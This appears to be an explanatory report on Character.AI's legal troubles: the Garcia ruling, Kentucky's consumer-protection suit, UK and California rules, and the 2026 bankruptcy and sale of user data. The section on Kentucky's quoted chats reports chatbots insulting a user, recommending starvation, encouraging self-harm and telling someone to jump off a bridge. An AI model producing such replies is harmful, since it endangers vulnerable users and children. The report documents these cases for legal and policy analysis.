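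If a company argues that the First Amendment protects its ranking of characters because its recommendations are its own speech, it will find it harder to claim that it only passes on content from others.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia, who sued over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, relied partly on product liability law. This law can make a manufacturer owe damages for a dangerous design or a missing warning, sometimes even if the manufacturer was not careless. But courts generally do not treat ideas as products. For example, a reader usually cannot sue over a book's plot, although they can sue over a book that falls apart and injures someone.

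On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims against Google. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She declined to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech, although the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

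The judge was ruling on the company's request to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The company had not relied on Section 230 in its request, so the ruling did not settle whether Section 230 applies. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

How the law should treat a platform's selection of characters is also unsettled. A jealous mafia boss character is an idea, but a system that recommends him to a 13-year-old seems closer to a design choice, such as leaving out an age check, because the company builds the system and can change it without rewriting any character. A trial might have tested this argument and brought out evidence about how Character.AI ranked its catalog.

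Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, Reuters reported (Horwitz 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders on January 8, 2026. This was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

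The Kentucky Attorney General calls the platform defective but bases the case on consumer protection, privacy and unjust enrichment. The state can therefore try to show that the company misled people about safety, without having to prove that a particular chat caused a death. It is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the company give up its profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,000 for each willful violation.

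Kentucky argues that the replies are the company's own content under Section 230 because the company controls the model, its training and its filters. If so, who wrote the character would be largely irrelevant.

Kentucky also alleges that the company designed characters to keep children engaged at the expense of their wellbeing. It makes this claim about both user-created and company-created characters, and says the company creates new characters in response to demand and market trends. If so, the company imitates what is popular, which researchers have not shown that ordinary creators do. Section 230 would offer little protection for characters the company wrote.

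The complaint also alleges that in December 2024 the company strengthened its warnings on existing characters called "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" instead of banning them. Kentucky could argue that this was the company's own choice, regardless of who wrote the characters.

The unredacted parts of the January complaint focus on the model's humanlike behavior, weak age checks and filters, and Character.AI's statements about safety. They make no specific claim about how the company ranked or recommended characters. The state redacted many passages because they drew on documents the company considered confidential.

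### The chats Kentucky quoted

On October 7, 2026, Kentucky filed an unredacted version. Horwitz reported several conversations from it, which the state dates to 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starving for a week or two. Another encouraged a user considering self-harm. In a March 2025 email to the company's help center, a user complained that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

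If the transcripts are accurate, the model could write such replies despite the safety measures the company had announced in late 2024. The transcripts do not show how often it did so. Horwitz notes that it is unclear under what circumstances the chats were produced. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the people in the chats were children, but did not give everyone's age.

It would help to know who wrote the characters and how many people used them. A character whose creator told it to be cruel raises different questions from a friendly one that became cruel. The earlier messages matter too, since a user may have asked for an abusive scene or edited the character's replies. Without this information, the chats are evidence about the model and its filters, but not about which characters engagement favors.

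Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has said it prioritizes users' safety. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, said it had played no role in developing the company's products.

### Rules for replies and rules for ranking

Regulators have mostly written rules about what chatbots tell users. British law goes further and also covers the systems that bring users to content.

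| Rule or case | Replies | Ranking and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* ruling, 2025 | Possible liability when a design defect leads to harm | Not decided |
| Kentucky's lawsuit, 2026 | Central to the case | No specific claim in the readable January text |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers illegal content and content harmful to children | Covered, for the same kinds of content |
| California's SB 243 | Covers self-harm, and sexual content for minors | Not covered |
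| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2025 | Asks how companies produce and monitor them | Asks how companies profit from engagement, but sets no rule |

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act applies to services that let users create chatbots and share them with others, much as it applies to social networks. Ofcom also treats what these chatbots write as user-generated content, which brings the platform under legal duties in Britain, whereas the same label would help it claim immunity in the United States.

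Those duties include assessing how the service's algorithms affect the risk that people will encounter illegal content. Platforms that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal but harmful material, such as content promoting suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom could therefore object if a platform recommended an anorexia coach character to a 14-year-old, but it would have much less reason to intervene over an adult being recommended a possessive boyfriend character whose content is legal.

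California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, places its duties on the company that offers the chatbot, regardless of who wrote the character. The company must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if users could reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

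An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part. Even the draft addressed what a chatbot does during a conversation, not how a platform ranks its characters. A platform can comply with the final law and still rank every lawful character by the number of messages it receives.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI's maker and six other companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The answers could reveal more about how engagement selects characters than the lawsuits have, but the inquiry does not itself require any company to change its rankings.

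### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Colin Adams, the chief executive, detailed the causes in a sworn declaration on October 13.

Running the models was the largest known expense. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to 404 Media figures relayed by Bot Mutiny. Together, these costs averaged about $9.5 million a month. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so even at that level the company would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs.

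Character.ai lost $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives its August revenue as $5.3 million, which implies total costs of $13.3–14.3 million. If computing and staff cost about as much in August as in the average month, about $4–5 million was left for everything else, including marketing and lawyers. Legal fees were probably well below that, although the operating loss may not include settlements.

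Besides adding legal fees, lawsuits can deter investors, and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulatory pressure did so for Character.AI. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more, so legal trouble may have determined when Character.AI failed, even though running the models cost it more.

The declaration also shows how the company's reasons for wanting engagement changed. Adams put the audience at 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform. Each user brought in about 44 cents a month and cost roughly 58 cents in computing. A subscriber who chats for twice as long pays the same fee and costs more to serve, whereas a user who sees ads can bring in more money by staying longer. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, which gave the company a stronger reason to promote characters that keep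 people talking. It is not publicly known whether the company changed its rankings in response.

### What the states asked of the bankruptcy court

Forty attorneys general told the court on October 14 that any sale had to address safety and privacy. They alleged, among other things, that characters posed as licensed professionals, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The states did not yet oppose a sale but reserved the right to object later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

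The states also worried that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors, because the company had adopted them voluntarily, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The court approved the rules for the sale on November 4. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. The judge could still add protections to the order approving the sale.

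By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. Their main concern was the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

### What happens to the catalog

Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder, was incorporated on November 13 and initially offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The final bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International.

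Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31 if the court approves it, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs does not.

Most of the catalog should survive the sale, but the buyer will not receive minors' accounts, and it is less clear what will happen to the characters they made. According to Kentucky's complaint, minors lost the ability to create public characters in December 2024, but some of their older characters may still be popular. The company has not said whether these will disappear or whether messages from minors will still count toward other characters' totals. The buyer may also receive the accounts of minors who said they were adults.

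Nor has the buyer announced how it will rank characters. Its promise on safety standards does not commit it to showing users different characters.

The bankruptcy also affects who can be held responsible. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company. States can continue to enforce consumer protection law, but they generally cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually try to acquire the assets free of old claims, so Smirks and Pangs may owe nothing for past conversations, though it would be responsible for what the same characters write under its ownership.
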